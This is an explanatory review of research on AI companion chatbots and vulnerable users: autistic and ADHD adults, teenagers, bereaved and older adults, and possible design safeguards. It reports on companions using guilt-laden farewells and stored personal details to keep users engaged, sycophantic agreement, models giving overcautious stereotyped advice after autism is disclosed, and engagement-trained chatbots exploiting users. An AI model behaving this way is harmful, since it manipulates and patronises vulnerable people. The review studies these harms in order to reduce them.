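Masking is largely a response to how other people behave. *The workplace masking experiences of autistic, non-autistic neurodivergent and neurotypical adults* cites a study of 223 autistic adults in which those who felt more stigma about being autistic also masked more. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research linking masking to exhaustion, a loss of identity and suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

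Unmasking, or no longer hiding autistic traits, can also be risky around other people. Autistic adults in *Reclaiming selfhood* feared that it would damage their relationships, so they did it gradually. A chatbot can't gossip or end a friendship, and one autistic participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of companion users, who worried that people judge oversharing, said, "I feel more safe sharing certain things with AI."

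A chatbot is also fairly predictable. It replies in writing, waits as long as the user needs and has no facial expression to interpret. Elías López, an autistic data analyst interviewed for Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, can't tolerate the noise of a phone call and rarely sees colleagues on his night shifts. He practises conversations with characters on the companion app Paradot, including how to talk about being autistic. He says the characters have made him more confident with colleagues and friends, who have reacted better to his diagnosis than he feared.

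The same qualities may increase reliance. Someone drained by a day of masking will probably choose a chatbot over ringing a friend if only the chatbot takes no effort to talk to. The relief doesn't make their colleagues any more accepting, so they may need it again the next day. Patient software also offers little practice at handling disagreement, and López himself complains that companions "say 'yes' to everything".

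But the predictability that makes a companion comfortable to use can also weaken attachment to it. López sometimes feels drawn to his characters when they flirt with him, but says their predictable replies end that feeling.

### ADHD, unfinished tasks and fear of rejection

People with ADHD often have practical reasons for using a chatbot. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, most of whom had ADHD or were autistic, about their use of chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. Participants used them to summarise long texts that strained their working memory. They also used them to break overwhelming tasks into steps, which may help someone who has put off a tax return for weeks more than sympathy would.

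People can use AI for both practical help and companionship. Eight of the 23 people used AI as a substitute for human contact, sometimes to avoid burdening friends, and some described one-sided relationships with chatbot characters. The summary figures combine all the conditions, so they don't show how many of the eight had ADHD.

Fear of rejection may be another reason neurodivergent adults turn to AI companions. Participants in *The lived experience of rejection sensitivity in ADHD* couldn't always tell a joke from a criticism. They often wanted to ask friends or family for reassurance, but doing so could embarrass them or get them called "oversensitive". A chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly without showing impatience. The published excerpts are about people, not chatbots, so the chatbot's appeal here is an inference. It is also an inference that repeated reassurance could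 strengthen the need for more, as it can with anxiety.

Someone with ADHD who finds it hard to leave an absorbing activity might be more affected by an app's daily rewards or by a companion that says "one more thing" when they try to leave. Or they might lose interest in the app within a week. The experiments on farewell messages did not test either possibility.

### What autistic people post about ChatGPT

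The broadest evidence on autistic users comes from social media. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove irrelevant posts, which left 3,984 of 6,013. One researcher then sorted relevant passages into themes and discussed them with the team.

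| Theme | Coded excerpts | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | **239** | |
| Translating between autistic and non-autistic communication | 86 | Softening a blunt email or checking a message for sarcasm |
| Getting started and organised | 58 | Turning a jumble of thoughts into a plan |
| Understanding oneself as autistic | 50 | Comparing one's experiences with diagnostic criteria |
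| Managing emotions without fear of judgement | 45 | Asking for help when overwhelmed at a public pool |
| **Risks** | **50** | |
| Reinforcing delusional thinking | 18 | Getting agreement with speculation about symptoms |
| Automating masking | 16 | Becoming unable to send an email without ChatGPT |
| Conflict with a sense of justice | 16 | Giving up a useful tool because of its environmental harm |

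Because the posts are self-selected, these counts don't measure how common any experience is, and nearly five times as many excerpts about benefits does not mean that benefits outweigh harms. Ma and colleagues could not verify that the writers were autistic or that they had written the posts without AI. People who don't speak or who need a lot of support are probably missing. The study also concerns ChatGPT, not companion apps, and help with an email is quite different from a romance with a persistent character.

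Most of the quotations that Ma and colleagues group under "delusional thinking" are about people using ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, and the label is too strong for these. Ma and colleagues attribute the danger to autistic users being unable to tell emotional validation from factual confirmation, but their quotations don't show this. In several, autistic users notice that ChatGPT tends to agree with people, and they warn others not to rely on it for a diagnosis.

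Self-diagnosis is another reported benefit. One person wrote that they found out they were autistic through ChatGPT, and that a professional confirmed it a year later. But a chatbot's agreeable answers could also mislead someone who isn't autistic, and readers can rarely tell from a post alone whether a self-diagnosis is correct.

The quotations about masking are more convincing. One user relied on ChatGPT for so many emails that they could no longer send one without it, and called the result "the ultimate masking". In the interviews by Giri and colleagues, 12 of the 23 participants described AI as a tool for masking. Someone can therefore unmask with a chatbot in the evening and use it to mask better at work the next day. People can come to rely on a chatbot for masking without feeling any affection for it, if they increasingly believe that their own words aren't good enough.

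### How disclosing autism changes a model's advice

Some autistic people tell a chatbot about their diagnosis, hoping for advice that suits them. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this disclosure in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* They listed 12 common stereotypes of autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Six language models then produced 120 variations on each dilemma.

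The researchers first checked that the dilemmas measured what they intended. They added statements such as "I have poor social skills" or its opposite and confirmed that the advice usually changed. Then they asked the model to choose one of two options each time and compared its answers when the message disclosed autism with its answers when it didn't. The experiment produced 345,000 answers.

They measured the size of each change as:

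gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| ÷ the larger of the two,

where P is how often the model recommended a given option. A gap of 0 means that disclosure made no difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended turning down a social invitation 15.5% of the time without disclosure and 74.4% of the time with it, so its gap was (0.744 − 0.155) ÷ 0.744 = 0.79.

| Decision | Advice more common after disclosure | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
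|---|---|---|---|
| A social invitation | Decline | 6 of 6 | 0.79 |
| A familiar favourite or something new | Keep to the familiar | 6 of 6 | 0.73 |
| A date | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 |
| A confrontation | Let it go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation when the user disclosed autism. Disclosure had little effect in the dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence. The dilemmas in which the stereotyped trait changed the advice most were often not those in which disclosure did, so the models were not simply treating "autistic" as a synonym for the trait. Wohn and colleagues suspect that general caution and sycophancy also contribute, with models recommending what an autistic person would supposedly want to hear.

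The dilemmas were artificial, and real users rarely demand a choice between A and B. The six models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. Most importantly, the experiment shows that the advice changed but not that it got worse, since skipping the drinks may be right for someone close to burnout.

Eleven autistic adults disagreed about the models' cautious advice when researchers showed them examples in interviews led by an autistic member of the team. One was furious that a model had discouraged asking someone out, because "this sort of advice could have really negative effects on the person". Another objected, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A third thought the advice about asking someone out made some sense, and a fourth welcomed the caution and did not want a chatbot to push them into burnout.

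Most of the 11 would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. Some also judged the models less harshly after reading their explanations. One had expected the reasoning to be condescending and was surprised to find it concerned with the autistic person's comfort. An explanation can correct an unfair first impression, but it can also hide a bias, because a user sees one answer with a considerate reason and can't see how often the model gives other people the opposite advice.

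### How a remembered diagnosis could affect later advice

The experiment presented the disclosure and the question together, but a companion with memory could draw on a disclosure made months before the question. Suppose Nadia, an invented user, mentions in March that she is autistic while complaining about a noisy office, and the app stores this as a note. In June she asks whether to join her colleagues for dinner. If the app adds the note to the prompt, the model receives much the same information as in the disclosure condition and may be more likely to recommend staying at home. Nadia hasn't mentioned autism that day, so she has no reason to suspect that it affected the answer.

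This inference combines how memory features work with how models respond to disclosure. Wohn and colleagues did not test stored notes. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates carried over exactly, the app would advise Nadia to decline about 15 of every 20 invitations instead of three. The real effect could be much smaller, because one note among dozens probably has less influence than a statement at the start of a message, and the app might not retrieve it at all. The effect could also build up. If Nadia follows the advice and the app records that she prefers quiet evenings, a second note would then favour cautious advice.

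Researchers could test this by asking a companion the same questions with and without the diagnosis in its stored notes. One interviewee has considered using ChatGPT's temporary mode for such disclosures, so as not to "lose the control over how my identity is used". But participants in the study by Giri and colleagues knew about privacy risks and ignored them in moments of distress.

### Andrea's loss of Xander

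*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) gives the clearest account of what a companion app can mean to an autistic adult, though it covers a single case. From May to October 2025, Hollis corresponded with "Andrea", a middle-aged autistic businesswoman whose Replika companion was called Xander. Andrea described the relationship as her first real friendship "in decades". With Xander, she could write instead of speak and drop the manner she kept up at work. She turned to him during burnout and when noise or other sensations overwhelmed her. She could also imagine his touch without the sensory overload that physical contact gave her.

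A Replika update then changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship to Andrea, and a reset left little except the name. She tried other users' prompts and saved conversation logs to bring him back. She also tried ChatGPT, Nomi and Gemini, but said she could not "connect the same way with another AI again". She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for subscriptions she was trying to get refunded.

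Hollis interprets this as disenfranchised grief, Kenneth Doka's term for mourning that other people don't recognise as legitimate. Andrea wrote, "I try not to cry in front of my husband." Even her therapist, a grief specialist, only sometimes acknowledged the loss.

Other Replika users have grieved after updates, so Andrea's reaction was not peculiar to autism. Her case suggests why an autistic user might find a companion harder to replace, if few other relationships suit how that person communicates. It also shows that counting someone's contacts can miss this difficulty, because Andrea had a husband, a career and a therapist. But Hollis recruited her from a Replika forum and acknowledges being able to verify little of what she said. One person's account can't establish whether autistic users suffer more than others when a companion changes.

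### The missing comparison

Researchers don't know whether autistic adults or adults with ADHD are more easily influenced by companions. To find out, a study would need to compare people with a confirmed diagnosis to otherwise similar people without one, with both groups using the same companion for the same length of time. No published study appears to have compared attachment, dependence or susceptibility to bad advice in this way for either condition.

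The closest quantitative studies are surveys that relate autistic traits to emotional attachment to chatbots in general samples. A high score for autistic traits is not a diagnosis, and people with high scores may also be lonelier or more socially anxious. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on conversational AI dependence, finds that both loneliness and social anxiety are associated with problematic use. A link between autism and dependence could therefore be due to loneliness, including loneliness caused by how others treat autistic people.

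Questionnaires may also record practical reliance as emotional dependence. An autistic employee who uses a chatbot to interpret a manager's messages might well feel uneasy when it is unavailable, as someone might without their glasses. In a good study, researchers would ask participants whether they miss the help, the company or both. They would also compare autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of loneliness and test whether both groups are equally likely to accept the same bad advice. Autistic participants might be less susceptible than others, or no different.

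Evidence of lasting benefit is just as thin. *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?* concludes that companions may provide temporary support, but it bases this on existing theories of loneliness, not a trial. Catherine Lord, a psychologist who specialises in autism, told *Scientific American* that she knew of no real data showing a therapeutic benefit for autistic users. López's progress is encouraging, but he might have gained confidence anyway.

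### Protection and the neurodiversity objection

One argument for special protection is that autism often occurs alongside other psychiatric conditions. Ruttenberg (2026), in *You must not fool yourself*, cites estimates that up to 68% of autistic people have at least one additional psychiatric diagnosis and that autistic people's suicide risk is three to six times that of non-autistic people. A companion with many autistic users would therefore probably have more users in crisis. Ruttenberg adds that developers are deploying mental health tools they have not validated for neurodivergent users.

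Some autistic people also report trouble recognising when a relationship is harmful. A participant in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens* described difficulty in "negotiating boundaries and identifying red flags". An AI companion that uses guilt to keep a user talking might exploit the same difficulty, though the participant was describing relationships with people. Many adults who aren't autistic have also stayed too long in harmful relationships.

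Supporters of neurodiversity regard autism and ADHD as natural human variation, and they have reason to be suspicious of protections designed by others. Glazko and colleagues, all neurodivergent, cite a survey of wearable technologies for autism in which only 10% met needs that autistic people had expressed, such as help with communication or sensory overload. The rest aimed to make autistic people's behaviour appear more typical. Glazko and colleagues argue that accessible technology should let people direct their own support.

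A rule restricting companions for autistic adults would take away a place to practise from people like López and could cause many users at once a loss like Andrea's. It would also give people a reason to hide their diagnosis from the chatbot, and so to mask in one of the few places where they had stopped. The models' cautious advice is already a mild version of such a rule, because it steers people away from parties and dates on the basis of a diagnosis. Several autistic interviewees found this advice patronising.

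People can raise this objection without thinking that chatbots are good for autistic people. Some of the sharper critics of chatbots are autistic users, including one quoted by Ma and colleagues who stopped using AI because of its social and environmental harms. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* reports that the autism community disagrees about whether people should take such advice from chatbots at all, and adults can answer that question differently for themselves.

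The available evidence supports checking how companions treat people who disclose a diagnosis more than it supports limiting who may use them. Experiments have shown that disclosure changes what models recommend, but nobody has shown that autism or ADHD makes a person easier for a companion to manipulate. An autistic adult who is suicidal needs protection because of the crisis, as anyone else would. The interviewee who feared burnout could still ask for cautious advice without models giving it to every autistic person by default.

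## How the effect on vulnerable adults differs from the effect on children

Even people who object to protecting adults by group, such as Xu and colleagues, usually accept age as a reason to protect children. Much of the public concern about companions is about young people, particularly since Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Protections designed for children may not suit vulnerable adults, because the two groups are vulnerable for different reasons and many of those protections rely on a parent.

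The risks to adults and children overlap a good deal. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares what parents and teenagers write about companions on Reddit, uses Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker's list of risks to children. The list covers data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and compulsive use. An adult can face all of these, although a sexual conversation that an adult wants is not a harm in itself.

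### What surveys and forum posts show about teenagers

The best-known figures come from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 carried out in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and more than half did so at least a few times a month. About a third of the users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. However, half of the teenagers distrusted companions' advice, and 80% put real friendships first.

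The 72% figure is probably too high as a measure of companionship. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey's definition included assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as digital friends. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

The figure is much lower for emotional support or advice alone. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, 12% of US teenagers said in autumn 2025 that they had got either from a chatbot. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for adults in February 2026: 20% of those aged 18 to 29, 13% of those aged 30 to 49, and 2% of those 65 and over. The surveys differ slightly in wording and timing, but they suggest that young adults use chatbots this way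 more than teenagers do.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 18.9% of the posts, the writer was frustrated at being unable to cut down, and in 12.6% the app came before everything else. Teenagers described lost sleep, falling grades and skipped classes, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. The posts were found by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so these percentages describe teenagers who were already worried about their use.

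### The closest study to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have tested minors and vulnerable adults in the same companion experiment. The closest, *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), showed the same two chatbot conversations to 284 US adolescents aged 11 to 15 and to one parent of each. In both conversations, a pupil complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was warm and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other was kind but mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

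Most of the adolescents (66.8%) and parents (53.4%) preferred the warm chatbot, while 13.8% of the adolescents and 28.8% of the parents preferred the more transparent one. This could mean that warmth appeals more to young people, but the paper describes the parents as choosing for their child in one place and for themselves in another. If they were choosing for their child, the gap may only show that parents are cautious.

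Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, and the researchers did not specifically recruit vulnerable parents. Claims that companions affect children more than vulnerable adults, or less, therefore rest on indirect comparisons between studies with different people, products and questions.

Among the adolescents too, those who preferred the warm chatbot were more distressed. They scored 6.4 points higher for anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. A child can therefore have some of the same vulnerabilities as a distressed or isolated adult, in addition to being young.

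### Five differences

| | Children and teenagers | Vulnerable adults |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement and impulse control** | Still developing | Developed in most, but illness, grief or lack of sleep can weaken them |
| **Learning about relationships** | Forming their first expectations | Usually have past relationships to compare, but may have lost them |
| **Cause and duration** | Age, which changes on a known schedule | A condition or event that may last days or a lifetime |
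| **Money, sexual content and legal capacity** | Limited money, no legitimate access to sexual content, and parents who decide many things | Their own money, lawful access to sexual content, and the right to decide |
| **Who can notice and intervene** | Parents and teachers, who have some authority | Friends, relatives or clinicians, who can usually only persuade |

### Judgement and impulse control

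Executive function is the set of abilities that let people plan, keep information in mind and stop themselves acting on impulse. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined test results from 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Performance improved quickly between ages 10 and 15 and more slowly until 18, then levelled off between 18 and 20.

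*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* cites a study of 5,404 people in 11 countries which suggests that adolescents reason as well as adults by about 16, but that their impulse control and resistance to peer influence keep improving into their twenties. A 15-year-old might therefore be able to explain exactly how a companion works and still be unable to stop using it.

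Adults can lose some of this control. *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age* (Ferguson, Brunsdon and Bradford, 2021) tested 350 people aged 10 to 86 on the same tasks. Working memory and the ability to suppress a response began to decline as early as ages 30 to 40 and kept declining into old age. A 70-year-old and a 14-year-old might get similar scores on such a test, but the older person has decades more experience to draw on. The study excluded people with mental health or autism diagnoses, and none of this research involved chatbots, so it offers little guidance on how a depressed or manic adult would respond to a companion.

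Children's understanding of chatbots also changes with age. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18. They draw on a theory in which the youngest children treat an AI as a social partner, older children understand what it does but not how, and adolescents can reason about how it works. *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* reports that children thought a chatbot could think and decide about as well as a human but was less able to feel.

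People can know that a chatbot is artificial and still respond to it socially. Jayathilake and Ma found this in children, and it was also true of the adults who mourned their Soulmate companions. Teenagers and most adults probably differ less in understanding than in self-control. Adults with cognitive impairment, such as Thongbue Wongbandue, are an important exception.

### Learning how relationships work

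Teenagers learn to argue, apologise and set limits largely by doing these things with other people. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026), a university press release, describes a commentary by the psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues. The commentary warns that adolescents who take every quarrel to a chatbot may get less practice with people, and that those who get used to constant agreement may come to expect it from friends and partners. These are predictions, and Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how their digital interactions affect their relationships.

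Teenagers' accounts suggest that what they learn from companions can help or harm their relationships with other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. One writer said a chatbot's constant attention had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a boy that they liked him.

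Most adults already have friendships, family ties or past partners to compare with an AI companion. A widow who had a good marriage knows that someone who loves her can also want her to stop talking and go to bed. Her main risk is losing the habit of seeing people, whereas a child might never form it. But a 35-year-old who has never had a close friend may be learning about relationships from a companion much as a teenager would.

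### Cause and duration

Childhood ends with age, so a company that knows a user's date of birth can work out when child protections should end, even though people don't mature suddenly at 18.

Unlike children's vulnerability, adults' vulnerability does not follow a schedule set by age. Someone may open an account while happily married, lose a partner three years later, struggle badly for six months and then recover. A person with bipolar disorder may be well for years between episodes, while dementia usually gets worse. A question about vulnerability at sign-up would miss the person who later loses a partner, and a permanent label would be wrong most of the time for the person with bipolar disorder.

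### Money, sexual content and legal capacity

Teenagers can spend a parent's money, but an adult may have savings, several credit cards and nobody who checks the statements. Subscriptions and in-app currency can therefore cost an adult far more. Adults also benefit more from being free to spend, since a companion may be a pleasure they can easily afford.

The same sexual conversation can require different treatment for a child than for an adult. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi describe a post by someone who told a chatbot they were underage, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted touching in the role-play. A company should prevent this whatever the child says they want. For an adult, the main question is whether they want the conversation and can stop it. When Replika removed erotic role-play from everyone's companion, many adults felt the company had taken away part of a relationship.

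The law generally presumes that adults can make their own decisions, including unwise ones, and a diagnosis does not by itself overturn that presumption. A parent can refuse to let a 14-year-old have a companion app, but relatives need much stronger grounds to make that decision for an adult.

### Who can notice and intervene

Parents notice less than many safety tools assume. According to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, 64% of US teenagers in a Pew survey used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said theirs did. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety. Of the 318 posts that Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied, only 10 mentioned that family or friends were worried about the writer's use.

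A parent who finds out that a child is using a companion can set limits, take the phone away or arrange help. An adult who lives alone may have nobody who notices how late they stay up, and a relative who does notice can only raise the subject. The survey of Belgian students suggested that therapists are often unaware of companion use too.

### The same farewell at 14 and at 70

Suppose an AI companion answers "goodnight" from two hypothetical users with "You're going already? I'll be all alone until you come back." One is Leo, who is 14, gave a false age when he signed up, and gets the message at 10:45 pm. The other is Margaret, who is 70 and lost her husband two months ago.

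Leo knows that the character is software, but he may still feel responsible for it. In one of the posts in Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's study, the writer described feeling guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they knew it was not real. Leo also has little experience of people who use guilt to keep someone close, so he might take the message as a sign of affection. Even if he recognises the pressure, he may find it hard to stop.

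Margaret has probably heard a guilt trip before and may recognise this one. But the message also describes her own evening. She might stay because she knows how it feels to be alone all night, or because the house is quiet and she does not want to end the conversation. She may also like being needed, as De Freitas suggests bereaved older people might.

The likely harms differ as well. Leo may be tired at school, and if this happens every night, he may come to think that people who care about him should make it hard to leave. Margaret can sleep late if she is retired, but she may already be sleeping badly. She can also buy an expensive subscription without anyone knowing. Ten more minutes of company might be good for her, though, so it is harder to count the delay as a harm.

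Leo's mother could see the light under his door and take the phone, and a teacher might ask why he keeps falling asleep. Margaret's chatbot use is less likely to be noticed. When her son rings on Sundays, she tells him that she is fine, and her doctor may ask about her sleep but is unlikely to ask about a chatbot.

Nobody knows which of them would stay longer, since the farewell experiments studied neither teenagers nor bereaved people as a group.

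### Why age checks and parental controls miss vulnerable adults

Age checks don't protect vulnerable adults such as Margaret, because they are designed to let adults through. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could easily sign up with a false age. A perfect check would close that gap for children such as Leo, but Margaret would still have the same access. Replika and Nomi are officially for adults only, so age-based protection doesn't help any of their intended users.

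Parental controls depend on someone with authority over the account. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age checks for all users and favours a "child flag", which a parent sets once on a device to tell apps that the user is underage. It also supports tools that let parents set time limits and adjust privacy settings. Margaret could set similar limits for herself. If her son could impose them secretly, they would protect her only by giving him control over her private life.

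Age checks can also drive away people who value their privacy. One of the teen-relevant posts was by someone who stopped using a platform after it asked to verify their face. An adult who confides in a companion about an illness might react the same way.

### What it takes to detect a vulnerable adult

Checking a user's age requires one fact, but detecting vulnerability in an adult requires collecting or inferring information about their health and private life, and keeping it up to date. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped users of AI companions by psychological risk, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and loneliness that they had completed for research. A company without such answers would have to infer the same information from users' conversations.

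Those inferences would often be uncertain. Chu and colleagues also had a language model label users' messages (as distress or a request for help, for example) and the chatbots' replies. The model's agreement with two human annotators was 0.70 and 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.66, which means much of the difficulty comes from the messages themselves.

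Even an accurate detector would mostly flag the wrong people if the condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 adult users are in a crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else:

people in crisis whom it flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

other people whom it flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of flagged people who are in crisis: 90 ÷ 585 = 15%

Detecting vulnerable adults may be acceptable if the companion only asks whether the person is all right, but it would be hard to defend if the company locked the person's account or rang a relative. Detection could also create a new risk for the people it was meant to protect, because a list of lonely or grieving users would be useful to anyone who wanted to sell them something.

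### What adult autonomy changes

Adults often restrict a child's choices for the child's own good, partly because the child will later be free to make them, whereas an adult who loses a choice may never get it back. Taking an AI companion away from Margaret would therefore need strong justification beyond her age and bereavement, such as evidence of serious danger or evidence that she cannot currently understand the decision.

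Autonomy is a much weaker objection to removing the guilt-inducing message. Manipulation interferes with choice, so removing the message leaves Margaret freer to decide whether to stay. A company could remove it for everyone without finding out who is grieving. However, adults who enjoy possessive characters might reasonably want to switch them on.

Teenagers also have some claim to autonomy. In several posts that Namvarpour, Chang and Razi studied, the writers supported limits on sexual material but objected to losing companions they used for comfort or creativity. A 17-year-old's objection deserves more weight than a nine-year-old's, even if the law treats both as minors.

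### Young adults and neurodivergent teenagers

People in their late teens and early twenties have the legal rights of adults but some of the vulnerabilities of adolescents. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 US chatbot users aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. The younger group was lonelier (5.7 against 4.9 on a scale from 3 to 9), worried more about losing close relationships and found chatbots slightly more comforting. Only among the younger group were lonelier people more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans, but this difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. The survey included no minors and cannot show what caused these patterns.

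Neurodivergent teenagers belong to both groups compared here. In the Character.AI posts, one student with ADHD and borderline personality disorder used the app "to deal with reality". Kim and colleagues' sample included only 15 adolescents with an autism diagnosis, too few to analyse separately with any confidence. Ha and colleagues think that disabled teenagers, among others with poor access to support, may benefit particularly from chatbots, so they could also lose more from restrictions.

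A neurodivergent teenager can lose their protections all at once when they turn 18. Parental controls end and the adult version of the app becomes available, often in the same year that they leave school and the teachers who knew them. They still have ADHD or autism, and may still be in a relationship with an AI companion that they started at 15.

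## Design changes that could reduce harmful influence

A design change can reduce harm only if it acts on the cause. A reminder to take a break does not address flattery, and a companion that never flatters users may still plead with them to stay. The table lists seven safeguards, the mechanisms they address, and the kind of evidence behind each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
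| Neutral farewells | Messages that delay leaving | Tested on people, in single conversations |
| No simulated distress | Guilt about leaving the companion | Tested on people, but only as one pleading message |
| User-controlled memory | Stored details that help a companion persuade | Proposed; a trial tested memory itself, not users' control over it |
| Advance notice of persona changes | Grief at losing a familiar character | Proposed; an experiment with an imagined update tested a related option, keeping the old version |
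| Limits on engagement rewards | Training that favours manipulative replies | Tested mainly on models, with simulated users |
| Disagreement with false beliefs | Sycophancy | Tested on people, in ordinary disputes |
| Routes to human help | Reliance on a chatbot in a crisis | Tested on models, with scripted users |

The tests on people used general adult samples, so any benefit to distressed or isolated adults is an inference.

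### Endings, memory and rewards

More apps could adopt neutral goodbyes, as Flourish has. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, most people who received one sent nothing more. But a neutral goodbye changes only the last message. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that ended every reply with another question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop, it asked him to describe the feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you."

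Drawing on teenagers' accounts, Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions let conversations end naturally and not express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. Some users might still feel responsible for the companion. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about how the companion would manage if they could no longer talk to it. As a possible remedy, the researchers point to Tamagotchi toys, some of which grew up, found a partner and left without dying. A similar ending for a companion might let users stop without feeling that they had abandoned it.

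Namvarpour and colleagues want users to control a companion's memory because people differ in what they want it to remember or forget. Ruth, the invented user whose companion used her father's death to argue against cancelling, could delete the companion's note about his death. But she would have to foresee the misuse, and she may want the companion to remember him on Father's Day. A rule that kept personal notes out of any message about leaving or paying would protect her while letting the companion keep the note.

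Warning users before a persona change gives them time to save conversations or say goodbye, but it probably doesn't prevent grief, since many Soulmate users mourned despite about a week's notice. Keeping the old version available may help more, though in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues it only partly reduced the mourning participants expected to feel.

Developers can limit how much a model is rewarded for engagement during training. Williams and colleagues found that neither filtering out harmful conversations nor adding safety examples reliably stopped a chatbot from exploiting users who rewarded it. Giving engagement less weight may be simpler, since Meta's assistant lost less helpfulness when users' heart reactions counted for less in its training. Neither experiment measured whether real users were better off.

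More direct evidence supports designing chatbots to disagree with users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less sure they were right after a chatbot criticised their behaviour than after it agreed with them. But the experiments involved ordinary disputes, and someone who is becoming delusional might respond to contradiction by switching to a chatbot that agrees.

### When someone refuses human help

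In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with the simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending it after users refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

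Repeating a recommendation to seek help does not guarantee good care, however. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Claude Opus 5 answered one refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This is kind, but it offers the chatbot in place of the help the user has just refused.

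Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. In one real conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a companion encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she said she couldn't afford one. Asking about cost might have led her to a free service, while repeating the advice would only have reminded her of the problem.

Nepal and colleagues do not know how persistent a chatbot should be, because nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help. They tested models without the extra instructions that consumer apps add.

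### Reminders that may not help

A label that quotes a chatbot's instructions may reduce its influence more than one that only says it is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

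The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Most companion users know this too, so a notice that a character is designed to keep them talking might work better. This is a guess extrapolated from political arguments, and the effect could fade after users had seen the notice many times.

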